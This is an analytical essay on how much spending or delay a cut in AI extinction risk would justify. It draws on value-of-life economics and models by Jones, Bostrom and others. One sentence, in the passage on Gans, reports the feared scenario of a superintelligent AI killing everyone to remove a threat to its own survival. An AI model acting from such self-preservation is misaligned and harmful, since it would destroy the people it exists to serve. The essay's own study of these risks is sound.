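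These studies can't settle the question for extinction, since most of them involved fewer than 1,000 deaths and the rest of the world survived. Schelling's argument about mourning applies fully to extinction, which should make anyone uneasy about relying on it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) starts from the opposing intuition that extinction is worse than the sum of all the deaths, because it would also destroy humanity's history, heritage and whatever future it might have had. But its introduction also raises the possibility that the past matters only for the opportunities it gives people alive today. The paper's model adds that having children can partly make up for an individual's death, but nothing can make up for extinction.

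Another reason for a higher price requires no view about humanity as a whole. A worker who takes a dangerous job knows that their savings will go to their family if they die. In Hammitt's equations, the more people value what they leave behind, the less they pay to avoid death. Extinction would kill the heirs too, so the same worker should pay more to avoid a given chance of dying with everyone than the same chance of dying alone. Wage studies can't show how much more.

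Surveys find that people will pay extra to avoid deaths they dread. The studies Hammitt reviews put the value of avoiding a fatal cancer at one to three times that of avoiding a fatal traffic accident. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, survey answers in Taiwan implied a VSL of $3 million to $12 million, compared with about $2 million for fatal lung disease two years earlier. Hammitt leaves open whether this was considered judgement or panic. Richard Posner, the American judge, chose a VSL of $28 million for human extinction to reflect its horror. For a future population of 12 billion, that came to $336 quadrillion. A one-point cut in extinction risk would then be worth $3.4 quadrillion, or 28 years of today's world output.

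Nobody could pay such a sum, and a premium for catastrophe raises what people could pay much less than Posner's total suggests. In the worked example, doubling the value of a life raises what a person would pay for a one-point cut in risk from 64% to 78% of one year's consumption, or from 15% to 26% of each year's consumption for ten years.

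## Whether going from 95% to 94% is worth as much as going from 2% to 1%

Both cuts prevent 83 million deaths in expectation, because each lowers the chance that all 8.3 billion people die by one percentage point. If survival has value S and extinction has value E, lowering the risk by D is worth D × (S − E), which doesn't depend on the baseline risk.

S may differ between the two cases. Someone who puts the risk at 95% may think humanity would most likely survive because a war or a depression stopped AI research for decades. The extra 1% of futures in which people survive would then be poorer and more violent than the ones that someone at 2% has in mind. Another pessimist may think people would survive only if AI were very well understood, and that such an AI would also cure most diseases. These beliefs about what survival would look like change the value of a one-point cut, but a 95% estimate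 alone doesn't. If survival would be equally good in both cases, the two cuts have the same value unless something else depends on the baseline.

### Russian roulette

The amount people would pay to reduce a risk does seem to depend on how large the risk is to begin with. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a puzzle by the economist Richard Zeckhauser. You must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can pay to have one bullet taken out first. Most people would pay more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, though both remove a one-in-six chance of death. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, say a rational player should pay more to remove one of the four.

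*Zeckhauser's roulette*, a forum post, gives a version that is easier to follow. A player with no heirs, whose money vanishes at death, should pay exactly as much to go from four bullets to three as to go from two to none. With four bullets, three stay in the gun whatever the player pays, and they kill half the time. The player can ignore that half, because money is useless in it. In the other half, the hammer falls on one of the other three chambers, and one of those is loaded unless the player pays, so paying removes a one-in-three chance of death. Removing both bullets from a two-bullet gun does the same. The two cases still feel different to the post's writer, because someone who refuses to pay in the two-bullet game and dies could have survived by being less stingy.

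The same reasoning applies to the cut from 95% to 94%. In 94 futures out of 100, the person dies regardless and has no use for money. In the other six, the cut removes a one-in-six chance of death. A person with no heirs should therefore pay as much for this cut as for taking the only bullet out of a six-shooter. With the cut from 2% to 1%, the person dies regardless in only one future, and in the other 99 the cut removes a 1-in-99 chance of death. If well-being were proportional to wealth, the person would pay 16.7% of their wealth for the first cut and 1% for the second.

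Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. It follows from the standard formula for VSL, which Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, credit to Jacques Drèze (1962) and Michael Jones-Lee (1974). Let p be the baseline risk of death and w the person's wealth. Let u(w) be the person's well-being if they live, and v(w) the value they place on what they leave behind if they die. Their expected well-being is

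(1 − p)u(w) + p v(w).

A tiny cut in risk, ε, raises this by ε[u(w) − v(w)]. Paying a small sum m lowers it by m times the expected marginal utility of money, which is (1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w), where the prime marks the extra well-being from one more dollar. The most the person would pay is the m that makes the loss equal to the gain. Dividing this m by ε gives

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)].

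The baseline risk appears only in the denominator, so it affects how much the person minds losing a dollar but not how much they gain from living. If money is worthless after death, v′ is zero and VSL grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), so VSL at a 95% baseline is 20 times its value at a baseline near zero. If a dollar left to heirs has some value, the effect is much weaker, as the table shows for someone whose VSL would be $10 million with almost no baseline risk.

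| Value of a dollar if the person dies, relative to a dollar if they live | VSL at 2% risk | VSL at 95% risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10.2 million | $200 million | 19.6 |
| One-fifth | $10.2 million | $42 million | 4.1 |
| One-half | $10.1 million | $19 million | 1.9 |
| The same | $10 million | $10 million | 1 |

Most people could not pay 1% of $200 million for a one-point cut, so the top row overstates what they would actually pay. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this limit on what people can spare the "high-payment" effect. In their numerical example, a dollar is worth a fifth as much to a person if they die as if they live. That person would give up 19% of their wealth to cut their risk of death from 95% to 94%, and 5% to cut it from 2% to 1%.

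For ordinary deaths, it is uncertain whether people will pay more or less for the same cut in risk when their baseline risk is higher. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, consider people who have heirs and whose wealth is largely future earnings, which stop at death. If a parent dies, the family may need each remaining dollar more than if the parent had lived, so a higher baseline risk makes the parent less willing to spend. They cite a 1987 survey by Smith and Desvousges in which most bids were larger at smaller baseline risks, and a panel study that found no clear effect.

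Extinction would leave no heirs, which removes that source of doubt. The annuities in Breyer and Felder's model would also fail, because they pool people's savings to pay whoever survives, which works only if some members die while others live. The top row of the table therefore applies to money that a person would otherwise keep until after the danger has passed, though no study shows that people at high risk behave this way.

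### What the money would otherwise have bought

Governments that followed these payments would spend far more per life on people in great danger than on everyone else, which Pratt and Zeckhauser advise against. They ask what people would agree to before they knew how much danger they would be in. If everyone had the same wealth, people would want each public dollar spent where it prevented the most deaths, regardless of the baseline risks of those it saved. A dying patient spends freely because they have little other use for their money, but public money keeps its full value to the taxpayers who provide it.

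A formula from Hammitt and Treich shows how misleading it can be to judge a project by what people would pay for it. Suppose a project saves 20 of 50 people who would otherwise die, and that well-being is proportional to wealth. If 1,000 people share the danger, each person's risk falls from 5% to 3%, and together they would pay about 21 times one person's wealth. If only 60 people share it, each person's risk falls from 83% to 50%, and together they would pay 40 times one person's wealth, even though the project still saves 20 lives.

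Porat and Tabbach (2010), in *Risk of Death*, give the example of a seriously ill man with $4 million and no family. He spends $500,000 on an operation that raises his chance of survival from 40% to 50%. Since he still has a 50% chance of dying, and would then have no use for the money, the operation costs him only $250,000 in expectation. It costs society the full $500,000, because other people could have used the money after his death. Porat and Tabbach say that prominent economists, including Weinstein, Shepard and Pliskin in a 1980 article, overlooked the problem this creates for willingness to pay. They also criticize Pratt and Zeckhauser for implicitly assuming that a person's wealth disappears at death.

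That assumption is correct for extinction. Nobody would be left to live in the houses or draw the pensions, so the usual reason for ignoring the dead-anyway effect in public decisions no longer holds. Whether the effect applies to public decisions depends on when people would otherwise have used the money.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, has people choose between consuming now and spending on safety, with the danger arriving at the end of the period. They maximise

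u(c) + (1 − risk) × (value of the future).

People in Jones's model enjoy their consumption, c, in full before they find out whether they survive. A dollar spent on safety therefore takes away a dollar's worth of present enjoyment, however likely they are to die later. Spending is at its best level when the marginal utility of consumption equals the fall in risk from one more dollar times the value of the future. The baseline risk does not appear in this condition. It was also absent from the earlier worked example, so the person there would pay the same for a one-point cut at 95% as at 2%.

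The two models describe different dollars. Suppose that a share a of the money for safety comes out of consumption before the danger arrives, and that the rest would have gone into savings for afterwards. If a saved dollar and a consumed dollar are equally useful to people who live, the expected cost of each dollar spent on safety is

a + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + ap.

This matches the denominator of the VSL formula, with a in place of the relative value of a dollar after death, so the ratios in the table still apply. The ratio is 1 if all the money would otherwise have bought consumption before the catastrophe, and 1.9 if half of it would have. Roughly a quarter of world output goes into investment. If safety spending displaced consumption and investment in those proportions, and the investments paid nothing until after the danger, a dollar of safety spending would have an expected cost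 of 76 cents at 95% risk and 99.5 cents at 2%. A one-point cut from 95% would then justify about 1.3 times as much spending as a one-point cut from 2%.

This ratio would rise if whole societies came to believe in a 95% risk. They would stop building things for a future they did not expect to see and consume more in the meantime, so giving up a little consumption would matter less to them. But they would spend more on each point only because they valued each extra dollar less, since a point would still save the same number of people.

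### Other dangers

Cutting the risk from AI is worth less if something else might kill everyone anyway. Let p be the chance that AI causes extinction, and q the chance that an independent danger does so in the same period. Humanity survives both with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), so a one-point cut in p raises the chance of survival by (1 − q) points. If q is 50%, the cut prevents 41.5 million expected deaths instead of 83 million.

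Most published estimates of the other dangers are far too small to change the value of a one-point cut in AI risk much. On Toby Ord's figures, nuclear war and engineered pandemics would together reduce that value by only 8%, even if every full-scale nuclear war killed everyone, which Ord does not believe. Jones includes other existential risks in the rate at which people discount the future, and also expects them to make little difference if they are small. The philosopher David Thorstad has emphasised extinction risk in later centuries, which lowers the value of surviving this one for a similar reason.

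Economists have studied the same problem for individuals. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, found that a background risk of death lowers the value of a statistical life, substantially if the risk is large and negligibly if it is small. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024) calls this the "why bother" effect and notes that it can work against the dead-anyway effect when a person faces two risks at once. If money is worthless after death, the two effects cancel exactly. A second danger that kills with probability q makes the cut in the first risk (1 − q) times as useful, but it also makes the person's money (1 − q) times as useful, so the most they would pay does not change. If the money would instead have bought consumption before the catastrophe, it keeps its full value, so a one-point cut is worth less.

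The value of a cut from 95% to 94% therefore depends on which risk the 95% covers. If it is the total risk from everything, the cut prevents the full 83 million expected deaths. If it is the risk from AI alone, the cut prevents fewer, because other dangers could still cause extinction. The difference is largest for people who think AI could kill everyone in many separate ways. Ten independent dangers, each with a 26% chance of causing extinction, together give a total risk of about 95%. Eliminating one of them, a cut of 26 points in that danger, raises the chance of survival from 4.9% to 6.7%, a gain of less than two points. Eliminating the last one, once the other nine are gone, raises it from 74% to 100%.

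Analysts who judged these projects one at a time could make a serious mistake. Suppose that eliminating each danger costs as much as five percentage points of survival are worth. The first project gains only 1.7 points, so they would reject it. But all ten together cost as much as 50 points are worth and gain 95.

Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) make a related argument about medicine in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*. Health agencies usually judge a programme against one disease only by its effect on that disease. This may badly understate its benefits, because people who expect to survive one disease have more reason to protect themselves from others. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) started from the fact that an individual cannot die twice in an earlier version, *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*. They found evidence of these spillovers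 in data from the United Nations' immunisation programme, between causes of death linked by people's behaviour rather than by biology. Fwu-Ranq Chang replied with a model in which efforts against different diseases can also replace one another under some conditions. The AI equivalent of this substitution would be a government that fixed one danger, declared the problem solved and cut funding for work on the others.

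Catastrophes that make people poorer without killing them interact differently. In a simple example from *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters that will each halve consumption at a known future date. People facing only one of them would give up as much as 33% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent it. People facing both would give up 40% to prevent just one, because the other would leave them poorer and they would value their remaining consumption more. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, well short of 80%, because giving up consumption to prevent the first disaster makes any further sacrifice hurt more.

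If each disaster costs 35% of consumption to prevent, each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since preventing one disaster is worth 40%. Yet the best policy is to prevent exactly one, because after paying for it, people would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. Martin and Pindyck summarise the general result as "benefits add, costs multiply", measuring both in units of well-being. In another example, society faces many identical small disasters, each worth 2% of consumption to prevent at a cost of 1.5%. The best policy is to prevent 17 of them. If marginal utility rises faster as people get poorer, the number falls to nine or even six.

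Their result on background risk does not carry over to extinction. A second disaster raises the value of preventing the first only because it would leave survivors poorer, and extinction leaves no survivors. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, which extends the model to deaths, says that lower consumption causes a marginal loss of utility, while death causes a total loss for only part of the population. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, develop that extension using estimates of the value of a statistical life and find that people should be willing to give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. They also find that the risk of pandemics raises what people would pay to avoid purely economic disasters, but a pandemic, unlike extinction, leaves most people alive to be poorer.

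The multiplying costs do carry over to extinction risk. In the worked example, a person would pay about 15% of consumption a year for ten years to cut the risk by one point, 26% to cut it by two points, and 94% to cut it from 95% to zero. How much people would pay for another point therefore depends on how much they are already paying for safety, and a world that has cut its risk from 95% to 2% may have little left to spend on the next point. For extinction, the combined gain from separate projects is larger than the sum of their individual gains, but the burden of paying for them also grows, so evaluating each project alone may lead to doing too little or too much.

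### Counting in odds

Some people who worry about AI instead measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay announcing a strategy of "death with dignity". He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that people should judge their work by how much it improved the odds rather than by whether it would save the world. On his logarithmic scale, a project that doubles a tiny chance of survival earns one bit of "dignity", even if the chance rounds to 0% both before and after.

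The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. The table uses natural logarithms, so one bit is about 0.69.

| Change in extinction risk | Odds of survival before | Odds of survival after | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 1 to 19 | 1 to 15.7 | 0.19 |
| 51% to 50% | 1 to 1.04 | 1 to 1 | 0.04 |
| 2% to 1% | 49 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 0.70 |

On this scale, the cut from 2% to 1% counts for almost four times as much as the cut from 95% to 94%, which counts for almost five times as much as the cut from 51% to 50%. The dead-anyway effect instead makes the cut from 95% to 94% worth much more than the cut from 2% to 1%, so the two arguments for treating the cuts differently lead to opposite conclusions about which is worth more.

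Log-odds are a natural measure of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns something new should multiply the odds that humanity survives by how likely the evidence would be if humanity were going to survive, divided by how likely it would be if not. Lowering an estimate of extinction risk from 2% to 1% takes evidence that is twice as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Going from 95% to 94% takes evidence that is 1.21 times as likely, and going from 51% to 50% takes evidence that is 1.04 times as likely. A safety researcher who persuades a confident optimist to halve a 2% estimate has therefore produced much stronger evidence than one who moves an undecided person by a point.

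Log-odds may also track how hard it is to reduce the risk. Suppose that survival depends on whether many things, such as good research, careful companies and luck, add up to enough. The chance of survival then follows an S-shaped curve as they improve. It rises slowly when the total is far too low, fast when it is close to enough, and slowly again when it is more than enough. On the logistic curve, which Yudkowsky had in mind, equal improvements add equal amounts to the log-odds of survival. An improvement that adds 0.1 would cut a 95% risk by 0.5 of a point, a 50% risk by 2.5 points and a 2% risk by 0.19 of a point. The same work would therefore save five times as many people at a 50% risk as at 95%, and 13 times as many as at 2%.

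Nobody has measured that curve, and others are equally easy to write down. In Jones's model, each extra dollar removes a constant share of whatever risk money can remove. A measure that removed 1% of the total risk would achieve far more at a high baseline, cutting 0.95 of a point from a 95% risk but only 0.02 of a point from a 2% risk. Both curves describe how many points a given effort removes, and neither changes how much each point is worth.

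Treating log-odds as value leads to strange choices. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% raises the log-odds of survival by 0.70, and so does cutting it from 95% to 90.4%. The two cuts would therefore count as equally valuable, even though the first prevents about 83 million expected deaths and the second about 380 million.

Using log-odds also causes trouble when a project could backfire. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of survival and must choose between two plans. The safe plan raises the chance to 6%. The risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 15% or lower it to 1%, for an average of 8%. Someone who averages the log-odds would reject the risky plan as worse than doing nothing, because the fall to 1% is larger on that scale than the rise to 15%. Yet the risky plan prevents about 250 million expected deaths, three times as many as the safe one. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns against desperate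 schemes for other reasons, mainly that they seldom work as well as their inventors expect. Anyone who doubts the 15% for that reason should lower it before comparing the plans.

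## How much spending or delay a lower risk would justify

How much a government should spend depends on both what a one-point cut is worth and how far each dollar lowers the risk. Charles Jones, whose model came up in the last section, combines the two to ask how much of its income a selfish society, meaning one that cares only about people now alive, should spend on making AI safer.

### Jones's spending model

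The condition for the best level of spending is the one described earlier, which in symbols is

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Here c is consumption and x is safety spending over about ten years, −δ′(x) is the fall in extinction risk from one more dollar, V is the value of the rest of survivors' lives, and β discounts the future. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives a more useful version:

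x ÷ c = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is, as before, about 180 years of consumption. In one of Jones's cautious guesses, 1% more spending lowers a 1% risk by 0.01% of its size. The formula then gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so safety spending should be 1.8% of consumption.

For a fuller answer, Jones puts numbers on the curve mentioned earlier, in which each extra dollar removes a constant share of the removable risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% within ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If X is total spending measured in years of GDP, then

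risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^X.

With these inputs, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows how the result changes when he varies one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
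| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Spending falls when money is very ineffective, because it buys little reduction in risk, and also when it is very effective, because less is needed.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The risk, for example, could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that could be removed could be anywhere from none to all. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

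Society should spend nothing on reducing the risk if even the first dollar would be worth more as consumption. To test for this, Jones multiplies the most people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP, by the share of that risk that one year of GDP would remove and by the number of years in the period. If the result is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. The baseline gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3, so some spending is justified, but none would be if the risk were ten times smaller or if money were five times less effective.

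### Ten years of cost counted as one

This calculation seems to contain a mistake. In the baseline, people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. Yet the recommended spending, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, totals 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. An American who consumes $56,000 a year would pay $88,000 for a cut of a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at a VSL of $10 million.

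The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count ten years of lost consumption as if it were one. Counting all ten removes the factor of 10 from the test above and leaves 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero in the baseline and in every other row of the table. Spending 15.8% a year would be right if the risk were 10%, ten times the baseline. I roughly estimate that the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero would rise from 33% to more than 80%.

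In a simple calculation at the start of Jones's paper, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or 5% to 10% of income a year if people pay over ten to twenty years. But that is the price of removing the whole risk, which no one knows how to do.

The zeros also depend on a very pessimistic guess about how much risk spending can remove, so they don't show that safety spending is a waste of money. If a year of GDP removes half the removable risk, then the first 1% of a year's GDP, about $300 billion in the United States, removes only 0.7% of that risk. Jones assumed that figure, and no measurement exists to replace it. The next table keeps his other baseline inputs, counts the full ten years of cost, and varies how much of the removable risk the first 1% removes.

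| Removable risk removed by the first 1% of a year's GDP | Best spending per year for ten years, share of GDP | Total cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (Jones's baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.31 points |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.42 points |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.49 points |

Under these assumptions, a 1% risk never justifies spending much more than 2% of GDP a year, however effective the spending is. Jones's more modest conclusion, that society should spend at least 1%, holds if spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would remove between about 2% and 24% of the removable risk. The true figure could easily be in that range, but it might not be.

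People who doubt the danger will want to use a lower risk in the calculation instead. In *I think we will be ok*, a discussion of Jones's paper, the economist Joshua Gans describes the fear behind the paper as a superintelligent AI killing everyone to remove a threat to its own survival. How much an optimist should spend again depends on how well the money reduces the risk. With Jones's gloomy baseline and the full ten years of cost, spending is worthwhile only for someone who puts the risk above 2.4%. If the first 1% of a year's GDP removed a tenth of the removable risk, some spending would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.16%. So an optimist and a pessimist could agree on a budget if they agreed on what the money would do, and safety researchers can at least gather evidence on that.

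### When the price is less AI

Slowing or stopping AI gives up whatever growth and medical progress it would have brought, while paying for research does not. Jones studied the tradeoff between these benefits and a lower risk in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024).

Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the standard of living it has reached. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain in consumption is worth more than the 1% risk to everyone's life, which is true until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Based on evidence about the value of a statistical life (VSL), a year of life is worth about six years of consumption today.

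How long society should continue depends on how fast the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises with income. With logarithmic utility it rises slowly, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption and society should stop. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of 33%. With the curve from the worked example, constant − 1/c, consumption only has to rise by 57%, so society stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4%. With a curve whose marginal utility is 1/c³, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2.4%. When the whole risk comes at once rather than year by year, Jones finds that people with either of the last two curves would accept a risk of at most 2%.

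Richer people accept less risk for the sake of growth. Another television adds little to the well-being of someone who already owns three, but another year of life is worth more to them than to a poorer person because they have more to enjoy in it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) traces this idea to work by Robert Hall and Jones on why countries spend a growing share of their income on health as they get richer.

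The same reasoning gives a very different answer if AI also makes people live longer. Jones finds that even people with a sharply bending curve would accept a risk of about 25% if AI cut death rates in half. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future at 1% a year, the value of their remaining life is a year's well-being divided by 2%, the sum of the two rates. Halving the death rate lowers that sum to 1.5%, which makes life a third more valuable. A 75% chance of that life is as good as the certainty of the original, so people break even at a 25% risk. Without discounting, halving the death rate doubles the value of remaining life, and they break even at 50%.

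For someone who thinks only about their own survival, dying of cancer is as bad as dying because of AI, so only the total risk matters. This conclusion depends heavily on considering only one's own survival, which treats extinction as no worse than everyone dying separately and leaves out anyone not yet born. The argument also assumes that people must choose between risky AI now and no such AI ever, although in practice they could wait and make it safer first.

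*The Economics of p(doom)* estimates how much a planner acting for humanity would pay to remove the risk if AI is coming anyway. Growiec and Prettner put the value of removing a 10% risk at 70% or more of yearly consumption. They assume that AI will take over the economy's main decisions. They base their 30% growth rate on the past growth of computing power and assume that no shortage of energy or hardware will slow it.

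A rough calculation shows why the figure is so large. With logarithmic utility and the inputs described earlier, a year of life today is worth 10.8 years of consumption. Growth of 30% a year, discounted at 3%, adds another 10. Removing a 10% chance of losing all this is worth 2.1, as much well-being as a person would lose by giving up 87% of consumption every year. With ordinary growth of 1.75%, that share falls to 68%. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption instead lowers it further to 48%, which is still far more than any government spends on any kind of safety. But these figures are for eliminating the 10% risk entirely, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate what a partial cut would cost.

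They also conclude that if the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. This holds only if well-being has an upper limit. Without a limit, the planner can justify developing it, because the expected benefit of unlimited growth can outweigh the risk of losing everything else. Nobody has any evidence on how much people would enjoy incomes thousands of times higher than today's.

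### How long a delay is one point worth?

The trade-off between risk and delay is easier to see in lives than in utility. About 62 million people die every year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI, if it doesn't kill everyone, would lead to medicine that prevents all those deaths. Each year of delay would then mean 62 million preventable deaths. A one-point cut in extinction risk prevents 83 million expected deaths, so it justifies a delay of about 16 months.

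This needs one correction. AI can save lives only in futures where it hasn't killed everyone, so the more likely extinction is, the less a delay costs. The longest delay that a one-point cut justifies is

83 million ÷ (lives AI would save each year × chance of survival after the cut).

| Share of deaths that AI medicine would prevent | Risk cut from 2% to 1% | Risk cut from 50% to 49% | Risk cut from 95% to 94% |
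|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.4 years | 2.6 years | 22 years |
| Half | 2.7 years | 5.2 years | 45 years |
| A tenth | 14 years | 26 years | over 200 years |

A one-point cut in extinction risk is worth the same in every column, but the delay it justifies varies. Someone who expects disaster should be willing to wait decades for it, while for someone who expects AI to go well, waiting more than a year or two would lose more lives than it saved if the medicine was good enough.

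Counting years of life instead of lives usually justifies a longer delay. Extinction would kill people who have about 40 years left on average, but most deaths in an ordinary year are among the old. If AI medicine gave ten more years to everyone who would otherwise die in a given year, delaying it by a year would lose 620 million years of life. Cutting extinction risk by one point would save an expected 3.3 billion, which at low levels of risk would justify a delay of more than five years. If the medicine reversed ageing, though, an 80-year-old would have as much to gain as a child, and the justified delay would fall back to 16 months.

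A delay in AI would push back the testing and distribution of new drugs as well as their discovery, so the years those steps take don't make the delay less harmful. Ordinary medical progress would reduce the harm, because researchers might find some of the same cures during the wait.

Lost output is a separate cost. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026), in *One Quadrillion Dollars*, suppose that AI permanently raises American productivity by 50%. That adds $15 trillion a year, which they value at about $300 trillion in total. A one-year delay loses only about $15 trillion of this, because the gains still arrive a year later. For Americans who think AI is unlikely to kill them, a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth $29 trillion to $34 trillion, which would justify a delay of about two years if lost output were the only cost. Counting lost medical progress would shorten the acceptable delay.

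Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, addressed this question for a general audience in the September 2026 essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* A few days later, in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) replied to a reader who worried that safety rules could make the United States lose its huge bet on AI. He said the country should get more comfortable with losing it, because he estimated that all the money invested in AI so far equals only a year or two of economic growth, while the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI are quadrillions of dollars or more.

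Wolfers is right that the investors' money is small by comparison, but as he says himself, there are quadrillions on both sides, so whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk. Americans should support a safety rule whose only downside is costing investors $1 trillion if it lowers extinction risk by at least 0.03 percentage points. A rule that also delayed the gains by several years would have to lower the risk by whole percentage points.

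### Choosing a launch date

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the 1990s, applies this reasoning to when to launch it, considering only the interests of people now alive. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with a fatal heart condition, because everyone alive today will die of something if nothing changes. Critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

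His first model has a single choice, to launch now or never. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

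In Bostrom's model, discounting at an ordinary rate of 3% a year lowers the highest acceptable risk from the widely noticed 97% to 44%. The 1,400 years then have a present value of 33 years, and the 40 years have a present value of 18. The highest acceptable risk would be about 29% if the 40 years were instead worth 23.1 discounted years, as the American health department's tables imply for a 40-year-old.

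Bostrom doesn't think the choice is now or never, so he asks how long people should wait if safety research lowers the risk each year. The table gives some of his answers, calculated without discounting.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9 years | 16 years |
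| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The longest waits mostly occur when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is fast, the risk soon becomes small enough that the wait is short, and if it is slow, waiting is often pointless. A 3% discount rate barely changes the best wait when progress is fast but lengthens it greatly when progress is slow. If safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years for a starting risk of 50%, and from 14 to 93 years for a starting risk of 95%.

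The table's rule is roughly that waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who will die that year. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses a similar rule, with the danger of some other catastrophe in place of ordinary deaths. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept larger risks, so sharing safety techniques with them might not make the world safer, because they could respond by launching sooner.

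Bostrom's waits are probably too short, because he assumes that the same share of people die every year. That share has to be 2.5% to give a life expectancy of 40 years, but the actual figure is 0.75%, since most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. A year's wait therefore involves less than a third as many deaths as his model assumes. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people should launch after eight months under his death rate, when the risk is still 19%. Under the actual rate, they should wait about 11 years, until the risk has fallen to 6%. The right wait is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but still far longer than eight months.

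Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the time before the system is built and the time between building and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest once the system is finished, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. In one scenario, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it.

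The advice to hurry depends on these rates of progress, which are guesses, like the effectiveness of money in Jones's model. If researchers learned little from the finished system, or if its developers couldn't keep it contained while they tested it, there would be less reason to reach that stage sooner. The pause also works only if the developers are able and willing to stop. A company with a finished product and several close competitors would find that difficult, and Bostrom says that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. Even when everyone follows the best plan, the risk at launch in the version of the model with safety tests averages between 4% and 21%, depending on the scenario.

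People would also disagree about the launch date. An early launch suits the old and the sick better than the young, because they have less to lose and may not live through a long wait. It also better suits people whose lives are going badly. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward. A healthy 20-year-old could fairly object that an earlier launch risks their life to save someone else's, though a dying person could say the same about a delay.

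In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader of the paper's forum version accepted that the calculation was technically correct but complained that it assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would cite it as a general case for going faster. Bostrom says that the paper doesn't support any particular policy by itself and that a full answer would have to consider future generations. The reader's prediction still seems reasonable, because "97%" is much easier to quote than the assumptions behind it.

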